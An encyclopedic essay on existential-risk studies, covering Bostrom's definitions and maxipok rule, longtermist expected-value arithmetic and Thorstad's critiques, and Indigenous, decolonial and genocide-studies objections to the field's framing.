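# Critiques of existential-risk studies and its "techno-utopian" framing

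## The field's founding ideas, 2002–2013

Existential-risk studies is the academic field that examines how humanity might die out, or survive but permanently lose its prospects, and how people could prevent either. Its researchers study threats such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered diseases and hypothetical superintelligent machines. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists four aims of the field: to identify the risks, map what might cause such catastrophes, understand what they would mean ethically, and devise strategies against them.

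Worry about human extinction is older than the field. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a 1955 manifesto that nuclear war might end the human race, and the philosopher John Leslie published a book on human extinction in 1996. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to set out a single category covering nuclear war, comets and future technologies, initially in a talk in Palo Alto in April 2001 and then in a paper that became the field's starting point.

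### The definition of 2002

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) begins by sorting risks into a grid of six cells by scope and intensity. A risk is personal, local or global in scope, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local group or all of humankind. It is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills them or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal "existential risks", and defined them as risks whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically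 curtail its potential".

On this definition, a catastrophe that people survive is still existential if it permanently ruins humanity's potential. The definition also excludes some enormous horrors. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He added that they could still be terminal for the groups they persecuted.

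Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense, so a danger counts if people cannot rule it out on the evidence they have. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some of those involved feared might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but in Bostrom's view the test was still an existential risk, and the first that humans had created. He thought that the greatest risks of the coming century would also come from human activity, above all from new technology, since humans had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. As a subjective opinion, he put the chance that an existential disaster would eventually happen at 25 per cent or more.

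Bostrom sorted the disasters into four kinds, naming them partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A *bang* is sudden extinction. In a *crunch*, humanity survives but can never develop into "posthumanity", his term for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things that people value.

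### The definition of 2013 and its four classes

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated the idea in the form that most later writers use. He defined an existential risk as one that could make Earth-originating intelligent life die out too early, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also extended the grid's scope up to "pan-generational" (harm to all or almost all future generations) and its severity up to "crushing" (death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). Existential risks are those that reach both levels.

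In this scheme, "humanity" means intelligent life from Earth, whether or not it still belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. If people changed themselves so much that biologists would class them as a new species, Bostrom would not call that a catastrophe in itself, and it might be very desirable. He thought that permanently preventing all such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom replaced posthumanity with *technological maturity* as the measure for sorting outcomes. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. He supposed that such a civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run conscious minds on computers. It need only be able to do these things quickly, whether or not it chooses to. The four classes of existential risk depend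 on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and in what condition.

*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In one scenario from 2002, somebody designs a virus to spread unnoticed for a long time and then kill nearly everyone it infects. Bostrom pointed to Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones.

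*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off. As an example of levelling off, Bostrom imagined a world regime that blocks further technological change and makes its own overthrow impossible through universal surveillance and drugs or other chemical control of the brain.

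In a *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had and cannot be corrected later. In the version Bostrom called "unconsummated", machines might replace biological minds and build a rich and capable civilisation but not be conscious, so that there is arguably no one to enjoy its wealth. In the "ephemeral" version, things start well and then decay, for example because humanity has split into factions that nothing can reunite.

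The last class is *subsequent ruination*, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects that are later ruined. For example, a hostile and more advanced alien civilisation might conquer a humanity that had spread among the stars. Bostrom included this class for completeness. People today can do little about it beyond reaching maturity in good order, but estimating what is gained by avoiding the other three classes requires some idea of how likely it is. Bostrom did not count the eventual running-down of the universe as ruination, provided that humanity had realised a good part of its potential by then, and called such an ending an existential success.

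Only the first two classes are purely descriptive. An observer could in principle tell whether humanity had died out or stopped short of maturity without any view about what is good. Calling a mature civilisation "flawed" or "ruined" requires a standard of value, so Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He also denied that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, since one might, for instance, prevent a worse one.

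Bostrom also used the idea of technological maturity to describe where humanity ought to be heading. He compared the present to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift in space for a very long time, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. If it slowed to a hover, it would stay up a little longer and then crash. Bostrom concluded that humanity should seek a sustainable *trajectory* towards maturity rather than a sustainable state at its present level, though he added that the shortest path might not be the best one.

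### Transhumanism, utilitarianism and maxipok

Much of what these papers mean by "potential" comes from *transhumanism*, the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology is valuable. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) described a loose movement that hopes people will one day use technology to become posthuman: to live far longer, think better and perhaps feel things no human can now feel. He argued that just as chimpanzees cannot grasp what it is like to have human ambitions or philosophies, people may be unable to grasp what posthuman life would be like. Such a life might still fulfil values that people now hold without fully understanding them.

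Nick Bostrom named three conditions for transhumanism to succeed: global security, technological progress and wide access to the results. In discussing security, he repeated his 2002 definition of existential risk almost word for word. He called security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project", reasoning that nobody will explore the posthuman realm if humanity goes extinct or destroys its ability to develop. He also wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", because the technologies it depends on could also do enormous harm.

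Two further ideas turn this hope into a ranking of priorities. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. A happy life in a million years adds as much to the sum as an equally happy life today, and it counts as a loss if a happy person who could have existed never does. *Expected value* is a way of comparing uncertain prospects by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it is better than a certainty of saving 50.

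Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that every year of delay in settling space means potential lives are lost, because the energy of stars now burning could support vast numbers of people. He concluded that a total utilitarian should still always put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because humanity might otherwise never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, so by this reckoning lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay that people today could cause or prevent is only years or decades.

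On a "person-affecting" view, which is concerned mainly with people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because of what it does to those people, not because potential future people are never born. Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who holds this view must weigh safety against speed, since people alive today will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. In his transhumanist essay of the same year, he also favoured moving quickly, other things being equal, because about 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman.

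Bostrom drew a rule from the utilitarian reasoning, which he called *maxipok* and stated first in 2002 and again in 2013: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He held that even a tiny cut in the risk has a very large expected value, because perhaps ten thousand trillion future lives are possible on Earth alone. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and he granted that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom remarked that a follower of maximin should start partying, since nobody can eliminate existential risk and the worst case is therefore always that the end is near.

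If the world stayed at roughly today's level of technology until the Earth became uninhabitable, Bostrom's 2013 scheme would class this as permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, even if people lived decently all that time. A transhumanist would object that no one ever got to try posthuman ways of living, and a total utilitarian would count the lives that could have existed across the galaxy but did not. Bostrom judged that the losses in such cases could be as great as those in extinction, so anyone who follows maxipok has to guard against stagnation as well as extinction.

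Bostrom stated that the calculation rests on simplifying assumptions, and he thought other moral outlooks would also support reducing existential risk. He cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a shared project that deserves loyalty. Bostrom also suggested that the living may owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. He acknowledged that moral theories could differ greatly on how much priority the task deserves.

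The word *longtermism* does not appear in these founding papers. Philosophers in Oxford introduced it several years later for the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Strong* longtermism holds that this is the top priority in important decisions. The reasoning already existed in 2003, however, and according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry also called *Astronomical waste*, people often cite the idea in favour of longtermism. They usually mean the value that would be lost if humanity never spread, rather than the value lost through delay, which Bostrom's title refers to.

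### The first institutions

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Three research bodies took up the subject over the following decade. Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it remained the best-known centre of this work until the university closed it in 2024. In 2011 Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small US think tank. A *global catastrophic risk*, a broader term than existential risk, is a risk of very large worldwide loss, whether or not humanity recovers. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012.

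The *effective altruism* movement took shape in the same years, with Oxford as one of its centres. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, for instance by comparing how many lives different charities save for the same money. Bostrom made a similar appeal in 2013, warning against wasting scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Part of the movement adopted existential risk as a cause and later supplied much of the field's staff and money.

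By 2013 the field had a definition, a rule for setting priorities and several academic centres. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, at the Cambridge centre, later criticised its founding combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which they called the "techno-utopian approach".

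## Does preventing extinction outrank preventing other mass deaths?

Much of the case for putting extinction first goes back to a comparison that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He supposed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

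Counting only deaths would reverse Parfit's ranking. In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills 99 per cent causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes only 80 million more. Parfit's reason was that extinction would also cut off future history. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. The argument therefore rests on a factual premise, that the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild, and a moral one, that it is a great loss if future people never live.

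Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student populations. In the main task, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone, and said which step was worse. Fewer than a quarter chose the step to extinction. The share rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It reached about three-quarters when participants read that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a far better world. The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and seldom think about the long run unless prompted. Cremer and Kemp stress that the overlap between lay and expert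 intuitions depends heavily on how the survey frames the choice. Participants who read about the far better world were also told to assume that the future will be good, which many critics of the field do not accept.

### The calculation

Bostrom quoted Parfit's passage in 2013 and added numbers. If a billion people can live on Earth for a billion more years, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore has an expected gain of 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives. This agrees with Bostrom's figure of at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

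His other calculation supposes that humanity spreads through space and that most future minds run on computers. In his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, he had already estimated that each century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. In 2013 he considered the whole accessible universe and arrived at 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life, or 10⁵² lives. Assuming only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate was right, he concluded that cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion billion (10²⁰) lives.

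That result does not follow from his inputs. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and the cut in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. Their product is 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times the figure Bostrom stated. Reading "billion" in the older British sense of a million million does not remove the discrepancy, because the inputs then give 10²⁴ lives and the stated result becomes 10²⁶.

Bostrom also made a unit error when he equated 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life with 10⁷¹ computer operations. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second but did not convert years to seconds. A year has roughly 30 million seconds, so the correct number of operations is about 3 × 10⁷⁸. The figure of 10⁵⁴ years is still consistent with his other assumptions. A star that powers 10⁴² operations a second could run 10²⁵ minds for five billion years, and his estimate for biological humans implies about 10¹⁹ stars.

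Neither slip helps a critic, because the corrected gain is larger than the printed one. But Bostrom's conclusion is the same despite an error of a factor of ten billion, which shows how completely it depends on the assumed size of the future.

Preventing extinction also comes out far ahead on less exotic estimates. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites one by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, Oxford philosophers who defend strong longtermism. They estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. Saving a life with malaria bed nets costs about $5,000.

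### Deaths below the threshold

Critics quote two of Bostrom's remarks more often than his arithmetic. In 2002 he listed disasters including both world wars, Chernobyl, smallpox and AIDS, and wrote that even the worst were tragic for the people immediately affected but, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He was explaining why instincts that people had formed by trial and error on such disasters might fail them in one that nobody survives. In 2013 he made a similar point with a graph of world population, on which the wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible.

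Just after stating maxipok, Bostrom refers to "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" without naming any. He then writes that if existential safety does good on a scale many orders of magnitude greater than the alternatives, altruists would do well to concentrate on it, but his arithmetic on the same page implies that the condition holds.

Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the field's harshest critics, illustrates Bostrom's arithmetic with a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution, and the other lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Torres holds that for Bostrom the answer is obviously the second. Bostrom's wording is more guarded ("one might consequently argue"), but his numbers do favour the second button. The philosopher Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, warned in 2021 that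 present problems can seem almost insignificant next to existential risk, while almost anything that improves the odds of survival comes to look justified. Cremer and Kemp add that strong longtermists have no principled guidance on when to put living people first.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes existential-risk studies for a "stunning lack of attention" to the large body of research on the history and prevention of genocide. Indigenous and decolonial critics have similarly said that the field neglects colonial mass death.

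A total utilitarian can fairly answer that a child's death from malaria counts exactly as much as a death in the final catastrophe, and that preventing extinction ranks higher only because of the people who would otherwise have lived later. That answers the charge of contempt for the victims of other mass deaths. But those victims still go without help when there is only enough money for one of the two causes, so much depends on whether the expected future is as large as Bostrom assumed.

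### Whether the danger is temporary

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* accepts total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument, but disputes how large the expected value of the future is. It starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. The model assumes that each century of human existence is worth *v*, that each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, or *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

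Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the present century plus the expected future after it. The value of the cut is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. A higher risk makes the same proportional cut larger in absolute terms, but it shortens the expected future that the cut protects by the same factor.

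If this century's risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, cutting it by a tenth lowers it from 16.7 to 15 per cent and gains 0.1*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*. That is a great deal but no longer astronomical, and the best work against poverty or disease could plausibly compete with it.

The result changes completely if later centuries are much safer than this one. Suppose that the risk is one in six now and falls to 0.01 per cent a century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*, and the same cut gains about 167*v*, more than 1,600 times as much as before. *High risk, low reward* works out how quickly this advantage fades as the dangerous period grows longer, for a cut of a tenth in a present risk of 20 per cent:

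| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 centuries of danger | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

So anyone who thinks that the present risk is high, and that reducing it has astronomical value, must also think that the danger will be short and followed by great safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils". Assuming that the value of each century grows helps less than one might expect, because it raises the value of reducing risk most when the risk is already low. If a century's value rises with the square of the time elapsed, cutting the present risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v* when that risk is 20 per cent and about five million *v* when it is 0.02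 per cent.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safe soon. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that even perfect unity among nations would have a limited effect. China and India each hold more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a single world actor would have less than seven times as much at stake as either of them. It would have only twenty times as much at stake as a country with 5 per cent, and the argument works only if risk falls by far more than that. Leopold Aschenbrenner has used an economic growth model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety and drive risk towards zero. In his model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural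 causes at one in ten thousand this century, and a hostile machine or an engineered disease might well reach Mars too.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining risks. This is a large gap, because it is one of the few proposals that would reduce risk quickly and keep it low.

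In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's example, the risk per century must average no more than about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times below the levels that many longtermists assume for this century. A seemingly tiny cut in total risk therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century. Thorstad also reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. Their most favourable model put the cost at 12.5 cents to $5 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, that rises to between $50 and $200, and their other two models give at least $7,100, compared with about $100 per year of life saved for the best global health charities.

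Ord has replied that Bostrom's calculation requires only some chance that risk falls in the long run, whether or not anybody's project causes the fall. He adds that a yearly risk of about one in a billion is not absurd, since the nautilus family has survived for some 500 million years. Ord agrees that a persistently high risk would shrink the benefit of reducing it now, and says that he made the point himself in *The Precipice*, but he disputes that persistently high risk is the natural assumption.

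This reply has force even for someone who thinks the time of perils is very unlikely. In the example with a one-in-six risk, if they give it only a 1 per cent chance of being true, the expected gain is about 1.8*v*, almost eighteen times the gain in the simple model. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 1 per cent chance, and the effect grows if later risk might fall even further. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils therefore settle the matter only if they are very strong, or if it is wrong to let remote possibilities count for so much.

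### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it always ranks some tiny chance of a good enough outcome above a large benefit that is certain. The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises to repay it with a fantastic reward. However little the victim believes the promise, the mugger can name a reward so big that anyone who simply maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet.

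Bostrom's example of a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in existential risk prompts the comparison. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that such arguments give a false sense of precision by attaching probabilities to mere beliefs. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes this objection and disputes it. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom conceded that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems, but he did not pursue them there.

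Defenders often answer that the risk itself is not tiny, and a one-in-six chance certainly isn't. But one donor or project may make very little difference to that risk, and the future may not be as vast as the calculation requires. Ord has acknowledged the second difficulty. He noted that such estimates may be sound as averages while drawing much of their value from the extreme end of the range, and he thinks there is a decent case for not comparing such prospects by their averages.

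One response is to deny that value grows without limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hundred billion people living in freedom, peace and great happiness on a restored Earth. It would go against common sense to trade this for a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better still, however good. If value has a ceiling, some probabilities are too small to justify a large and certain sacrifice, and we can refuse the mugger. But a low enough ceiling also removes most of the value of the 10⁵² lives that made Bostrom's tiny cuts in risk seem important.

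### Reasons that need no distant future

Other defenders of the field leave the astronomical numbers out. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already justifies much more spending on prevention. For example, American officials value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point saves 330,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $3.3 trillion. But officials meant the $10 million figure for small everyday risks, and it may not apply to the death of a whole nation.

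An argument that counts only people alive today can show that preventing extinction is well worth the money without showing that it should come first. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation. If bed nets kept saving lives at $5,000 each, they could save as many for $40 billion. A programme that achieved the same cut in risk for $100 billion would then be an excellent purchase for the American government, but bed nets would be a better use of charity. Bostrom reached a similar view in 2003 for anyone who cares chiefly about existing people and does not expect them to live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he placed in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease.

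Thorstad accepts that much of this work is worth doing. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he praised effective altruists for warning about pandemics before Covid-19, but distinguished doing good from doing the most good. Once the claims about extinction weaken, he said, preventing malaria might do more good.

Ord has argued that the two aims compete less than critics suppose, because smaller disasters can be *risk factors* that make an existential catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice* he estimated that if the great powers were certain not to fight one another, existential risk over the next hundred years would fall by about a tenth, or more than one percentage point. This gives longtermists a strong reason to prevent some mass deaths, but how strong depends on how those deaths would affect the rest of the world. By this reasoning, a war between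 nuclear powers would matter enormously, while a famine in a poor and isolated country might hardly matter. Bostrom made the general point in 2013, when he wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves.

### Longtermists against maxipok

Since 2025, maxipok has drawn sharp criticism from people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published that year, MacAskill argued that longtermists had thought too much about whether humanity survives and too little about how well it does afterwards. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but will then achieve only a tenth of what it could. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the best possible value in expectation, while making the surviving world as good as it could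 be would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this thought to argue against maxipok itself. It divides the benefit of any action into the part that comes from changing the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if it does. Following maxipok means considering only the first part. In the article's example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced biological weapons, and governments can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. That government would be somewhat authoritarian and would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. Maxipok favours forming it, even though doing so lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 per cent of what a free surviving world would be worth.

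The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, because then only survival on good terms would matter. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would drift towards the best path over time. The article replies that a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. It adds that groups with different values may divide future resources among themselves, which would leave many outcomes between these extremes.

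Preventing extinction has a clear advantage in that its effects last, whereas a reform of laws or values may wear off within a few generations and do nothing for the distant future. But the article argues that some arrangements may become permanent within the coming century, especially if people hand over control to artificial intelligence. These could include a world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. If so, delaying or improving those decisions could be about as important as preventing extinction. If no such arrangements become permanent, the case for maxipok is much stronger. Either way, preventing malaria deaths today ranks no higher, because both sides rank causes by their effects on the far future.

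## Indigenous, decolonial and feminist objections, from 2014

Other critics start from the claim that the world has already ended, many times, for particular peoples, whereas participants in the maxipok dispute treat its end as a future event. These critics work mostly in anthropology, Indigenous studies, literary criticism and feminist theory, and several were writing about climate change rather than Bostrom.

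### Worlds that have already ended

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro published *Há mundo por vir?* in 2014, and an English translation, *The Ends of the World*, followed in 2016. They draw on both modern talk about the end of the world and Amazonian myth. *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, a review of the book, quotes a list of the modern material that includes UN climate conferences, papal pronouncements, philosophical tracts, neo-pagan ceremonies and political manifestos. In *Is There Any World to Come?*, an e-flux essay on the same theme, they discuss a story of the Yawanawa, a people of the western Amazon, set in a time when "nothing yet was, but people already existed". Western readers are much more used to the idea of a world before people. If people can exist without a world, they can also outlive one, although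 the phrase "the end of the world" usually implies that both end together.

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro argue that the world of the native peoples of the Americas ended when Europeans arrived five centuries ago, and that the survivors had to go on living in a world the invaders ran. In their view, these peoples therefore know how to live after their world has ended, which everyone else may soon need to learn. According to Andrea Cavalletti, who interviewed the pair, they expect the Earth of the future to resemble present-day Brazil, with its inequality, ecological disasters and widespread poverty.

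Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argues from the history of his own people, one of the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes. Anishinaabe political authority traditionally shifted with the seasons among clans, lodges, bands and villages, depending on what the local ecosystems required. In the nineteenth century the United States forced many Potawatomi to move to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer therefore describes global warming as forced adaptation "once again".

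In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), Whyte thinks the Anishinaabe who first dealt with American settlers would see the present as dystopian science fiction, an idea he shares with the activist Lee Sprague. Anishinaabe today have little control over their old homelands, are poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, and are unknown to most Americans. Whyte calls the essay speculative, and the ancestors' reaction is imagined, but most of what he describes is history.

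In an earlier essay, *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016), Whyte observed that Indigenous projects to save native species usually have more local aims than the work of conservationists who dread mass extinction, though the two look similar at first. These projects try to keep particular plants and animals that a community has lived with for generations. For such a community, losing access to a species can be much like its extinction, even if the species thrives elsewhere.

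If Whyte is right, people who warn that climate change could bring ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration are describing what many Indigenous families have already lived through. They also often leave out who caused it. People who see catastrophe as a continuing result of conquest, rather than a future accident, will ask about land and political power instead of looking for a technical fix.

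But the Potawatomi lost a world in the sense of a homeland, an economy and a form of government, and they are still here to describe the loss, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do so. The history of Indigenous peoples is more relevant to collapses that some people survive than to extinction. Bostrom also counts such collapses as existential if humanity never recovers.

### The Americas after 1492

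One of the worst such collapses on record followed Columbus's arrival in the Americas. Epidemics, war, enslavement and hunger killed most of the people on the two continents, but historians disagree about how many had lived there. Twentieth-century estimates for 1492 ranged from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In 2019 Alexander Koch, Chris Brierley, Mark Maslin and Simon Lewis combined published regional estimates and arrived at about 60 million, with the middle half of their results between 45 and 78 million. They estimated that the population fell by about 90 per cent over the next century, a loss of some 55 million people, or roughly a tenth of the world's population. Whyte quotes a similar figure, 50 million, from the scholars Heather Davis and Zoe Todd.

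The harm done to Indigenous nations does not fit into a single category in Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. Where a whole nation died out, the harm was local in scope and terminal in severity, and Bostrom noted in 2002 that this had happened to several Indian nations. The number may be far higher. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes the activist Winona LaDuke, who counts over 2,000 Indigenous nations that have gone extinct in the western hemisphere, though any such count depends on how one defines a nation.

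The losses of the nations that survived are harder to classify, because whether a loss is endurable or terminal then depends on what sort of life people aspire to. The Potawatomi still exist and have their own governments, so their loss looks endurable. But they have not regained the Great Lakes, and a Potawatomi who wanted to live as their ancestors did could fairly call the loss terminal.

The collapse as a whole was not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity survived and kept its long-term prospects. The wider scopes he added in 2013 do not change this. They cover harm to many or all future generations of humanity, so his grid has no row for harm to every future generation of one people. It puts the permanent destruction of a nation in the same row as a recession in one country and separates them only by severity.

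The case is also relevant to Parfit's assumption that a remnant of humanity could rebuild. Native populations later grew again in many places, but under the rule of people who had taken their land. The comparison is imperfect, because after a worldwide collapse there would be no outside conquerors and no outside help. But the history of the Americas suggests that recovery depends on who holds power afterwards as well as on how many people survive.

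### Genocide and the definition

In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the book that contains *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods use this history to criticize Bostrom's papers. Both teach at Canadian universities and trained in literary studies. They object to his style as well as his reasoning, arguing that his lists and coined terms read like a government briefing and leave little room to question the assumptions behind them.

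These critics mainly object that Bostrom defined existential catastrophe so strictly that nothing in recorded history qualifies. They add that nobody could verify such a catastrophe until everyone was dead. This second objection is weak, because people can estimate the risk of an event that nobody would survive to confirm.

Schuster and Woods make a stronger argument when they use Bostrom's own definition. He counts a permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential, and people who commit genocide try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently. They cite the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that totalitarian ideologies aim to transform human nature itself. Bostrom could reply that destroying one people leaves most of humanity's potential intact. But his definition needs a standard of value, as he accepted, and someone who thinks much of humanity's worth lies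 in the variety of its peoples will judge the loss to be far greater than he does.

Schuster and Woods also checked Bostrom's claim that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2013 he reported that Scopus, a database of academic papers, held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the Scopus search in March 2020 and also searched JSTOR, an archive that mostly covers the humanities and social sciences.

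| Search term | Results in Scopus | Results in JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
| dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
| genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

The Scopus figures support Bostrom. The number of papers on human extinction had more than doubled since his search, but so had the number on dung beetles, which still outnumbered them 21 to 1. In JSTOR, "human extinction" has half as many results as "extinction" and far more than "genocide", which is implausible if the search was for the exact phrase. The search probably returned every text containing both words, so an article on human hunters and the extinction of the mammoth would count. Schuster and Woods warn that the totals for "extinction" also include psychology papers, where the word means the fading of a learned response. A search for "existential risk" found only just over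 100 results in each database.

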